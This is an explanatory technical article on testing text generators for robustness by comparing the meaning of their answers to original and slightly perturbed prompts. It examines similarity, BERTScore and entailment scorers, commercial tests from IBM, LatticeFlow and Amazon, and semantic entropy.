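# Semantic equivalence scoring as a robustness criterion for text generators

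## How a text generator is tested for robustness by comparing meanings

Semantic equivalence scoring tests whether a text generator gives steady answers. A text generator is a system, usually a large language model, that answers an input with free text. The tester makes a small change to the input, called a perturbation, that should not alter what a correct answer says, such as a typo or a paraphrase. The tester then measures whether the answers before and after the change mean the same thing. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as the ability to produce semantically equivalent output when the input keeps its meaning.

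Perturbations this small do change answers. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 perturbations from IBM Research, cites the benchmark *Brittlebench* (2026), in which accuracy fell by up to 12% and a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that bigger models are not necessarily more stable. Average accuracy also hides part of the effect. When Tran swapped easily confused words into multiple-choice questions, each model's accuracy hardly changed, but about fifty of its answers did, because the swap made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Detecting these changes requires comparing each answer with the model's answer to the original question.

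### From labels to free text

Comparing outputs is easy with a classifier, a system that picks one label from a fixed list, because the label either changes or stays the same. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sentiment analysis, where replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment should not change the predicted label. Ackerman and colleagues asked Meta's Llama2-Chat model, "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?", and it answered yes. When the question began with a capital "I" and had no question mark, it answered no.

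"No" happens to be correct there, so the perturbation changed a wrong answer to a right one. Robustness is separate from accuracy, since a system can consistently give the same wrong answer.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998. It tests a relation between two runs of a program, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) argues that this suits language models well because labelled data rarely exists for the tasks people now give them.

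Checking whether two outputs are identical is an unreliable test for free text. *Text Robustness*, LatticeFlow's documentation of a commercial test, gives an example in which a generator answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris" and a paraphrase of that question with "Paris is the capital of France." A program that checks for identical strings would report a failure, even though both answers state the same fact.

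Exact match fails even when the prompt stays the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting that removes random choice of words. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match exactly less than 8% of the time.

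### The test step by step

A test that compares meanings runs as follows.

1. The tester sends a prompt *x* to the generator and records the output *y*.
2. The tester applies a perturbation to get *x′*, sends that, and records *y′*.
3. A scorer, which is a model or formula that takes two texts, returns a number *s*(*y*, *y′*) for how far they agree in meaning.
4. The pair fails if *s*(*y*, *y′*) is below a cut-off *t*.
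5. After *n* pairs, the failure rate is *F* = (number of pairs with *s*(*y*, *y′*) < *t*) / *n*.
6. The system passes if *F* is no higher than a failure-rate limit *L*.

The test uses two thresholds. The cut-off *t* is the score below which a pair of texts counts as differing in meaning, and the failure-rate limit *L* is the largest share of such pairs a generator can have and still pass. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, 14 score below 0.80 and 6 score below 0.75. With a limit of 10%, the generator fails at a cut-off of 0.80 and passes at 0.75 on the same outputs. A reported failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which scorer and cut-off were used.

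Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied the scheme in about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. They compared strings for tasks with fixed labels, and used a small similarity model with a cut-off of 0.8 for free text. They had started from 0.6, a value from an earlier study that compared outputs by a different method. After reading preliminary output pairs, they chose the setting that kept 75% of the real failures in that sample, accepting the loss of the rest in exchange for fewer mistaken ones. The failure rate averaged 18% overall and 12% on question answering. They set no limit on the failure rate, but suggest that developers watch for a significant rise when a model or prompt changes.

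This method assumes that *x* and *x′* mean the same thing, but often they don't. Cho and colleagues found that bad perturbations were the most common source of mistaken failures; one misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Tran had a language model compare 313 original and perturbed texts. It rated the meaning as unchanged after every formatting or padding change, but after only 74% of word-level changes such as typos and synonyms.

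Some researchers filter the perturbed prompts first. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) requires *x* and *x′* to entail each other, because a one-way check would miss a rewrite that drops context. For medical prompts, *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) adds two language-model judges and a final audit by a clinical expert.

A test can also fail by chance. Cho and colleagues re-ran each of 99,099 failed tests nine more times. In 62% of them the failure appeared in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% it appeared in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems a little too optimistic, since the other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. A sensible control is to send *x* twice and score the two outputs against each other. Tran's catalogue includes an unchanged copy of the text for this purpose.

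### Three families of scorer

Token-matching scorers compare two texts piece by piece. The oldest ones count shared words. BERTScore, a newer metric, matches each token of one text to its most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, so "film" can match "movie". Because the score is an average, one altered word in a long answer has little weight.

Whole-text embedding scorers turn each text into a single embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Cho and colleagues used this method. It is fast and ignores word order and phrasing to a useful degree, but it measures relatedness, so two answers that disagree can still score high.

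Entailment scorers use a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "The train leaves at nine from platform 4" entails "The train leaves at nine", but not the reverse, because the second sentence does not give the platform. The usual working definition of semantic equivalence is therefore two-way entailment, in which each text entails the other. The tester can use the model's most probable label or require the probability of entailment to reach a cut-off.

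### Measuring a scorer's mistakes

Scorers of every family need testing themselves. As Terragni points out, the similarity score becomes part of the rule that decides pass or fail, so errors in the score become errors in the test. The standard check is to have people label a set of output pairs and compare their labels with the scorer's. The counts below are invented and cover 200 pairs at one cut-off.

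| | Scorer flags a difference | Scorer accepts as equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | 30 | 10 (false passes) | 40 |
| Meaning the same | 24 (false alarms) | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

A false pass is a pair whose meaning changed but which the scorer accepts, and a false alarm is an equivalent pair that it flags. The scorer flagged 30 of the 40 pairs whose meaning changed, a detection rate of 75%, and 24 of the 160 equivalent pairs, a false-alarm rate of 15%.

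Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on changed pairs (75%) and on equivalent pairs (85%), which is 80%. Plain accuracy can mislead when one kind of pair is much more common. A scorer that accepted every pair in the table would be right on 160 of 200, a plain accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

These errors feed straight into the failure rate. If *p* is the true share of changed pairs, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the test will report

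*F* = *d* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*).

With the values in the table, the measured failure rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.27, while the true rate is 0.20. Even a generator that never changed its meaning would have a measured failure rate of 15% with this scorer, and would exceed a limit of 10%.

Unlike the figures so far, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a scorer ranks a random equivalent pair above a random non-equivalent one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the scorer tends to rank pairs the wrong way round. If three equivalent pairs score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and two non-equivalent pairs score 0.90 and 0.60, the equivalent pair scores higher in four of the six possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. A cut-off still has to be chosen, even when the AUROC is high. If every equivalent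 pair scored between 0.70 and 0.79 and every non-equivalent pair scored below 0.70, the AUROC would be 1, but a cut-off of 0.8 would fail every pair.

Names for error figures vary between publications. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 reported failures by hand and give a "true positive rate" of 62%, which is the share of reported failures that were genuine, not a detection rate. The corresponding figure in the table is 30 of 54, or 56%. They looked only at pairs that had failed, so their review contains no count of false passes. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the cosine similarity of embeddings did not match "unknown" with another way of giving the same non-answer.

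### Why "close enough" is not "equivalent"

Sameness of meaning, taken strictly, is an equivalence relation. Every text means the same as itself; if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Mathematicians call that last property transitivity. A cut-off on similarity does not have it. Take three answers to a patient:

- A: "Take the tablet with food."
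- B: "Take the tablet with food or milk."
- C: "Take the tablet with milk."

Suppose a scorer gives texts A and B a similarity score of 0.86, B and C 0.86, and A and C 0.72. With a cut-off of 0.8, A is equivalent to B and B to C, but A is not equivalent to C. This problem is geometric, so better embeddings would not remove it. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If A and B are 30 degrees apart, and so are B and C, both pairs meet the cut-off, but A and C can be 60 degrees apart, where the cosine is 0.5.

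The robustness test compares every perturbed output with one original output, so the result depends on which output is the original. If the unperturbed prompt produces B, then A and C both pass, and the test does not detect that two patients who typed the question differently received different advice. If the unperturbed prompt produces A, then C fails.

*Semantic Similarity-Based Clustering of Findings From Security Testing Tools* (2022) describes this problem in grouping security reports. One report matched two others in its group but fell below the cut-off with a third because the two differed in length. Lowering the cut-off produced many false matches, so the paper linked reports through intermediate ones, which would also group A and C together.

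*Propaganda AI* (2025) assumes transitivity when it groups answers by two-way entailment. Entailment itself is transitive, but a model's predictions of it may not be. The paper's procedure starts a group with one answer and adds every answer that matches it. If it used the tablet scores instead of entailment predictions, it would produce one group when starting from B and two when starting from A.

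### Two commercial tests

Companies already offer tests of this kind. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* perturbs a sample of prompts (five by default) with typos, changes of case and punctuation, and paraphrases, then compares the new responses with the originals. In its description, IBM doesn't name a scorer or a cut-off. The printed formula gives the share of perturbations that change the response, but the accompanying text describes a score near 1 as robust. IBM's *Metrics computation with the Python SDK* confirms that a higher score means greater robustness, so the intended score is presumably one minus the printed formula. With five prompts and the same number of perturbations for each, one unstable prompt can change the score by 0.2.

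LatticeFlow uses a language model as a judge to compare each perturbed answer with the original and award 1, 0.5 or 0. The final score is the share of answers that the judge rates as equivalent. LatticeFlow calls a score of 0.9, or a 10% failure rate, "highly robust", but does not explain how it chose its score bands or how half marks count toward the share. The judge model also writes the paraphrases, so one misreading of a question could spoil both the perturbed prompt and the verdict on the answer. In Tran's check of perturbed texts, the judge made such a misreading when it accepted "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite that began "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning.

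## BERTScore in Amazon's semantic robustness test

Amazon also offers a robustness test and has published its formulas. The test is part of fmeval, an open-source library for evaluating language models, and of SageMaker and Bedrock, two managed services run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). For summarisation, one of the scores is BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced this metric in *BERTScore* (2019) to grade machine translations and image captions against reference texts written by people, and found that it agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics did. It now has wider uses, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as relevant to robustness.

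### How BERTScore compares two texts

BERT is a language model from Google that turns each token of a text into a contextual embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. "Bank" gets one embedding in "river bank" and another in "bank loan", whereas older methods gave it the same embedding everywhere.

Take an original text with *k* tokens and a new text with *m* tokens. BERTScore first computes the cosine similarity between every token of one text and every token of the other. The matching that follows is "greedy", which means that several tokens can share the same match. BERTScore then averages the best similarities in each direction:

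Recall *R* = (1/*k*) × the sum, over the original's tokens, of each token's best similarity to any token in the new text

Precision *P* = (1/*m*) × the sum, over the new text's tokens, of each token's best similarity to any token in the original

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Recall falls when the new text leaves something out, and precision falls when it adds something. Suppose "Take it before meals" becomes "Take it before meals unless pregnant", and the best match for each added word has a similarity of 0.5. If the other words match perfectly, recall is 1, precision is (4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6 = 0.83, and F1 is 0.91. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use.

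### One changed word

Suppose a typo in the prompt changes the generator's output from "Take it before meals" to "Take it after meals". The similarities below are invented, and the rows show the words of the original output. Unchanged words count as perfect matches here, although their real similarities would be slightly lower because the changed word affects the embeddings of the words around it.

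| | Take | it | after | meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | **1.00** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| it | 0.45 | **1.00** | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| before | 0.41 | 0.43 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| meals | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.52 | **1.00** |

"Before" and "after" have opposite meanings, but they appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings are fairly close. Recall is (1 + 1 + 0.80 + 1)/4 = 0.95. Precision and F1 are also 0.95.

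A simple formula gives the effect in longer answers. If one token out of *k* changes, its best match has similarity *c*, and everything else matches perfectly, then

F1 = 1 − (1 − *c*)/*k*.

With *c* = 0.80, the score is 0.95 for a 4-token answer, 0.99 for 20 tokens and 0.998 for 100. A cut-off of 0.97 would catch the change in a 6-token answer but miss it in a 7-token one.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because harmless rewording also lowers the score. If a 20-token answer keeps its meaning but swaps three words for synonyms, each with a similarity of 0.90, it scores 0.985. The answer of the same length that changed "before" to "after" scores 0.99, so any cut-off that rejects it also rejects the paraphrase.

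Word order is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but mean different things. Its AUROC was 0.76 on ordinary question pairs from Quora and 0.69 on pairs with swapped words, where older metrics scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Contextual embeddings evidently capture some word order, but an AUROC of 0.69 still means that BERTScore ranks about three in ten comparisons incorrectly. A BERT classifier trained only on the ordinary pairs scored 0.35 on the swapped pairs, and 0.83 after training on both kinds.

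### Weighting and rescaling

BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. A word's weight, called its inverse document frequency, is −log(share of reference sentences that contain it). Suppose "before" occurs in 1% of the reference sentences and the other three words in the example occur in 50% each. With natural logarithms, "before" has a weight of 4.6 and each other word 0.7, and recall drops from 0.95 to 0.86. If "before" is the common word and the other three are rare, recall rises to 0.99. Weighting makes a change to a rare word, such as the name of a drug, easier to detect, but can hide a change to a common word like "before" or "with". Zhang and colleagues found that weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation.

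The other adjustment is rescaling. In theory BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the scores occupy a much narrower band. Zhang and colleagues estimated a baseline *b* for each language and model by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. They then replaced each score *s* with

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

After rescaling, a typical unrelated pair scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. With an invented baseline of 0.80, the 0.95 in the example becomes 0.75. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so it can't make BERTScore better at telling a changed meaning from a paraphrase. It does change what a cut-off means, since 0.90 on the original scale becomes 0.50 on the new one. Anyone who quotes a BERTScore should therefore name the embedding model and say whether the score is weighted or rescaled.

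### How Amazon perturbs the prompts

*Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes three perturbations: typos from hitting a neighbouring key, random capital letters, and added or deleted spaces. Bedrock also converts text to lower case and writes numbers as words. Bedrock makes about five perturbed versions of each prompt, according to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*.

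These are all changes to the surface of the text. Unlike the IBM and LatticeFlow tests, Amazon's includes no paraphrases, so a good result is only weak evidence of how a generator handles rephrased questions.

Amazon's typos can also change the meaning. In Schwöbel and colleagues' example, "the lazy dog" becomes "the lazy dig". AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs* lists "the inaccurate conversion of numbers to words" among the changes that preserve meaning. "Inaccurate" is presumably a mistake, since an inaccurate conversion would change the question.

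### What Amazon compares

For most tasks, fmeval scores the original output against a reference answer and does the same for each perturbed output. If the original scores *s* and the *P* perturbed outputs score *s*₁ to *s*ₚ, the result for that prompt is the average absolute difference:

Δ*s* = (1/*P*) × (|*s* − *s*₁| + … + |*s* − *s*ₚ|).

The library then averages Δ*s* over the prompts, and a lower average is better. Because it takes the absolute difference for each prompt, an answer that improves can't cancel out one that gets worse.

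Open-ended text has no reference answer, so fmeval compares the output for each perturbed input directly with the original output. It uses word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the first. AWS's *Model evaluation task types in Amazon Bedrock* also gives word error rate as the robustness measure for general text.

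| Task | What the test compares | Measures in fmeval | Robustness result in Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended text | Perturbed output with original output | Word error rate | Word error rate |
| Summaries | Each output with a reference summary | ROUGE-N, METEOR, BERTScore | Change in BERTScore, as a percentage |
| Question answering | Each output with a reference answer | Exact match, quasi-exact match, F1 over words | Change in F1 over words, as a percentage |
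| Classification | Each output with the correct label | Right or wrong | Change in accuracy, as a percentage |

ROUGE-N counts shared words or word sequences, and METEOR also accepts synonyms from a list. Quasi-exact match ignores articles and punctuation. F1 over words combines precision and recall as BERTScore's F1 does, but counts only identical words.

In these published formulas, BERTScore compares each output with a reference text, not the original output with the perturbed one. The test therefore measures whether both outputs are equally close to the reference, which is a weaker condition than having the same meaning. Suppose the reference summary is "It is fall", the original output is "It is summer" and the perturbed output is "It is winter". Both outputs are wrong and would probably get similar scores, so Δ*s* would be close to zero even though the answer changed. Exact match has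 the same limitation, because a generator that moves from one wrong answer to another scores 0 both times.

Schwöbel and colleagues reproduce a sample report in which the model never gave an exact match on the question sets NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, with or without typos. Its exact-match score in the robustness test was therefore 0, and so was the change in that score, which is the best possible robustness result.

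Bedrock divides the change by the original score and multiplies by 100. This makes some sense, because Schwöbel and colleagues found in a trial of seven models that more accurate models tended to show larger changes, so the absolute figures make weak models look more robust. But the percentage becomes erratic when the original score is small. In the same sample report, the model's F1 over words on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ was 0.075 and the average change was 0.096. Bedrock's formula would give a robustness score of 128% for these averages.

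### Opposite mistakes

Word error rate comes from speech recognition, where the aim is to reproduce the speaker's exact words. Kim, Le and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* that even there it sometimes matches users' opinions poorly, because it gives every word equal weight and ignores whether the meaning is correct.

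The problem is worse for a text generator. In LatticeFlow's example, turning "The capital of France is Paris" into "Paris is the capital of France" keeps the meaning but takes four edits to a six-word sentence, for a word error rate of 0.67, ignoring capitalization. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" takes one edit, so the false sentence has a rate of only 0.17.

Length also distorts the result. Schwöbel and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Berlin is the capital of" with "Germany, and is also its most populous city". If the original output was just "Germany", the change requires seven insertions to a one-word text, which gives a word error rate of 7, or 700%. Both outputs would pass fmeval's factual knowledge test, which only checks that the expected answer appears in the output. That pair would add 0.07 to an average over 100 prompts.

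Amazon's team made some of the built-in prompts by taking the first six tokens of each sentence in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A model could reasonably continue such a fragment in two unrelated ways. The published formula also has no term for random variation, so a model that varies its answers to an unchanged prompt will show a positive word error rate even if the typos have no effect.

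BERTScore handles rewording much better than word error rate, but it gives high scores to some wrong answers. Schwöbel and colleagues compare two summaries with the reference "It is fall". "It is autumn" has a BERTScore of 0.98, and "It is summer" has 0.93. The correct summary scores higher, but only by 0.05. Word error rate would score the two equally, since each changes one word in three.

That gap becomes very small in Bedrock's percentage. If the original summary is "It is autumn" and the perturbed one is "It is summer", the change is 0.05/0.98, or about 5%. If only one of five perturbed summaries has the wrong season and the others don't change, the average is about 1%. Rescaling is meant only to make scores easier to read, but it can also change how stable the summaries look. With a baseline of 0.80, the scores become 0.90 and 0.65, and the 5% change becomes 28%.

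AWS acknowledges part of this weakness. In *Accuracy*, a page on how SageMaker grades answers, it warns that BERTScore may be unreliable on short texts when one important word changes. The warning is correct, since one word can carry most of the meaning of a short text, but it is too narrow, because the same change lowers the score even less in a long text. One of the test datasets Amazon supplies is for summarizing government reports, and its reference summaries average 553 words. At that length, changing "before" to "after" would lower the score by less than 0.001 if everything else matched perfectly.

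The same page describes BERTScore as a comparison of sentence embeddings, which would make it a whole-text embedding scorer. But the metric Zhang and colleagues published compares tokens, so one can directly calculate the effect of a single changed word.

### An average, with no verdict

Amazon's test reports averages and sets no cut-off or failure-rate limit. AWS tells users that a lower robustness score is better, but not how low it should be. The test uses 100 prompts from each dataset by default, according to AWS's *Create an automatic model evaluation job in Studio*.

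A mean score change of 5% could come from 100 summaries whose scores each changed by 5%, perhaps through harmless rewording, or from 95 that stayed the same and five whose scores changed completely. For a hospital or a bank, the second system could be far more dangerous. SageMaker saves a score for each prompt in a separate file, according to AWS's *Understand the results of an automatic evaluation job*, so a user can look for the worst cases, read the outputs and set a cut-off. Amazon doesn't supply a cut-off, so the user would have to justify the one they chose.

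The averages are more useful for comparing models. Schwöbel and colleagues used them this way in a trial that ran each model on 100 questions from each of three datasets, and they identified the model whose scores changed least relative to its accuracy. A developer could also run the test before and after an update, and investigate if the result gets worse. For summaries, a low figure is evidence that typos, odd capitals and stray spaces had little average effect on similarity to the reference, but it doesn't establish that the summaries kept their meaning.

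## Two-way entailment in semantic entropy

BERTScore gives "It is summer" a score of 0.93 against "It is fall" because the sentences are similar. An entailment scorer should reject the pair, since neither sentence follows from the other. The best-known use of two-way entailment on generated answers is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), to find wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next.

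### Grouping answers by meaning

The procedure takes one question and runs as follows.

1. Sample several answers, usually ten, changing only the random seed.
2. Start a group with the first answer.
3. Pair the next answer with the first member of an existing group, and put the question in front of both.
4. Run the NLI model twice, once in each direction.
5. If the result is "entailment" both times, add the answer to that group. Otherwise try the next group, and start a new one if none matches.
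6. When every answer has a group, compute the entropy of the groups.

The entailment check has to include the question because short answers depend on it for their meaning. "Paris" alone is not a statement, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

Comparing each new answer with only one member of each group saves time. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if they all mean the same, nine comparisons are enough. The shortcut assumes that equivalence is transitive. Kuhn and colleagues concede that errors by the NLI model can make the groups depend on the order of the answers, though they noticed no problem in practice.

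Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. If the model's probabilities aren't available, a simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group as *p*.

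Grouping helps predict mistakes. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy without grouping. AUROC measures how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones, so it is only indirect evidence that the groups are correct.

### Checking the groups against people

Kuhn and colleagues also checked the groups directly by labelling 300 samples from each of two question-answering datasets by hand. The two-way rule agreed with their labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and 95.3% of the CoQA samples (the main text says 95.5%). They then labelled 100 decisions on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, where much of the output was nonsense, and accuracy fell to 61%. A robustness test could have the same problem, because a bad enough perturbation may also produce garbled answers.

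A later audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), using Claude 4.5 and manual review, found 94% accuracy. Most errors were differently worded refusals with the same meaning that ended up in separate groups. Cho and colleagues had similar false alarms with embeddings.

These are plain accuracy figures, which can mislead when one kind of case is rare. In *Revisiting NLI* (2025), two people graded answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and agreed on 99.2% of them, but the correlation between their grades was zero, presumably because nearly every answer got the same grade.

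*Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that in a sample of 200 pairs merged by a small NLI model, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. This is the share of accepted pairs that were false passes. Calculating the detection rate would also require checking the pairs that the model kept apart. On the same two short-answer tasks, switching from comparing normalized strings to NLI lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points, so entailment isn't always worth using when answers are only a few words long.

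### From repeated samples to perturbed prompts

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty across samples from one prompt. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a kind of consistency check for random seed variation, and mention rephrased prompts only as a possible extension. A robustness test can reuse the method's comparison of two answers, but not the entropy of each prompt's answers.

Suppose a generator answers "Paris" ten times to the original question and "Lyon" ten times to a version with a typo. The entropy is zero for each prompt, although the typo changed every answer. Now suppose it answers "Paris" and "Lyon" equally often to both prompts. A test that compares one answer from each prompt would fail half the time, although the typo has no effect. A tester can tell these cases apart by sampling both prompts several times, grouping all the answers together and comparing each prompt's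 share of every group.

Ten samples may still miss a rare answer. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculated that, under a simple model of how often each meaning occurs, ten samples will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four. They also found that the simpler version of semantic entropy is usually too low with ten samples.

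Perturbing the prompt gives each answer its own question, so we also have to choose which question to put in front of each answer. Using the original for both seems safest, because then a typo can't affect the NLI model as well. This works only if the two prompts ask the same thing. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged 1,072 pairs of reworded questions and agreed with an automatic filter on 97% to 98% of them. The filter had already accepted these rewordings, so we can't tell much from this result about how many good ones it rejected.

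Like a robustness test, semantic entropy doesn't catch consistent mistakes, as Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement.

### Strict and lenient rules

Correct answers often differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the two-way rule put them in separate groups and the model looked uncertain.

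For longer texts, the same team used a more lenient rule, which accepts a pair if at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They adopted it because their NLI model, DeBERTa, missed more entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The table shows the result each rule would give if the NLI model made no mistakes.

| Original answer | Answer to perturbed prompt | Original entails new | New entails original | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
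|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute the cleaner with water. | Use water to dilute the cleaner. | Yes | Yes | Same | Same |
| The service began in 1998. | The service began on 1 October 1998. | No | Yes | Different | Same |
| Dilute the cleaner with water. Never mix it with bleach. | Dilute the cleaner with water. | Yes | No | Different | Same |
| Never mix the cleaner with bleach. | You can mix the cleaner with bleach. | Contradiction | Contradiction | Different | Different |

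If the exact day doesn't matter, the strict rule raises a false alarm over the date. The lenient rule accepts the answer that lost its safety warning, which could lead someone to mix bleach with another chemical and release toxic gas. Using one rule for every kind of answer therefore seems unwise.

Both rules also discard useful information, because they give the same verdict whether the perturbation added the warning or removed it. The two NLI results distinguish these cases. If the original answer entails the new one but the new one doesn't entail the original, the new answer has lost information. A tester could record these losses separately, but a person would still have to read them and decide which ones matter, since a missing day and a missing warning produce the same pattern.

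The lenient rule isn't transitive even with a perfect NLI model. "In 1998" matches both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 3 May 1998", which contradict each other. If "in 1998" is the first answer in the group, all three answers end up in it.

Even the strict rule has several versions, so the term "two-way entailment" alone doesn't fully specify the rule used in a test report. Kuhn and colleagues take the most probable of the three NLI labels, so "entailment" can be chosen at a probability just above one third. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) requires the probability of entailment to exceed a cut-off in both directions. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40, a cut-off of 0.5 in each direction rejects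 the pair, but the same cut-off accepts the combined score of 0.62.

### When a paraphrase changes the label

All these rules depend on the NLI model giving the same label to sentences with the same meaning. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein tested this in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024). In one of their test items, the premise (the text that may entail the other) was "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" and the hypothesis was "Sweat built up upon his face."

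One study tested six models trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, using only the test items that each model labelled correctly. Another language model paraphrased each hypothesis, and the study kept five paraphrases per item, all of which the NLI model had labelled as entailing the original hypothesis and being entailed by it. The NLI model then labelled the item again with each paraphrase in place of the hypothesis, and the label should have stayed the same. To check the paraphrases, two annotators read 100 pairs and marked 99% as equivalent.

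At least one of five paraphrases changed the label for 12.92% of items from MNLI and 23.71% of items from other datasets. The abstract calls these figures average "performance degradations", but they don't measure the drop in accuracy from a single paraphrase. On average, a single paraphrase must therefore change the label for between 2.6% and 12.9% of items on MNLI, and between 4.7% and 23.7% elsewhere.

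DeBERTa-large, the type of model that Kuhn and colleagues used, had a rate of 11.5% on MNLI, and a larger version did no better. The rates were far higher on ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult items, averaging between 41% and 49% across its three parts.

Among MNLI items whose correct label was entailment, 13.4% changed label, but only 2.8% changed to contradiction, so most of the changes were to neutral. This matters for a robustness test because, under the strict rule, one neutral result is enough to separate two equivalent answers. If an NLI model recognized a true entailment 95% of the time, independently in each direction, the strict rule would accept only about 90% of equivalent pairs (0.95 × 0.95). With a failure-rate limit of 10%, these false alarms would nearly reach the limit even if the generator made no mistakes.

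The six models came out in 2019 and 2020, and current language models would probably make fewer of these errors. But the experiment needs only the labels in an ordinary NLI dataset, so a tester could repeat it on whichever model they plan to use.

### Entailment against similarity

Despite these inconsistencies, entailment is much better than similarity at catching changed facts. Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, argue that similarity is the wrong basis for judging generated text. They note that "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" is very similar to "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine", though no one would accept both as translations of the same sentence.

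The test gives a metric one reference text and two candidates. One candidate is a correct paraphrase, preferably with quite different wording. The other is almost identical to the reference but contains an error, and the metric should give it the lower score. Nine types of error affect the meaning, including omissions, added nouns, wrong names and changed pronouns. Three affect only the quality of the writing: typos, jumbled word order and verbs that don't agree with their subjects.

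In one example about George W. Bush, the incorrect candidate text changed "he" to "she". BERTScore gave it 0.982, slightly higher than the 0.980 it gave the correct paraphrase. An NLI metric gave the incorrect text 0.000 and the correct paraphrase 0.951.

The table shows average results for translations compared with a reference. Guessing would give 50% in the middle columns. The last column shows how well each metric's scores matched human ratings of individual translations in standard benchmarks. BARTScore made the most correct choices of any older metric when all errors are counted together. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other.

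| Metric | Correct choices, all errors | Correct choices, errors of meaning | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.62 |
| BARTScore (F1) | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.59 |
| NLI with RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.45 |
| NLI with DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.44 |

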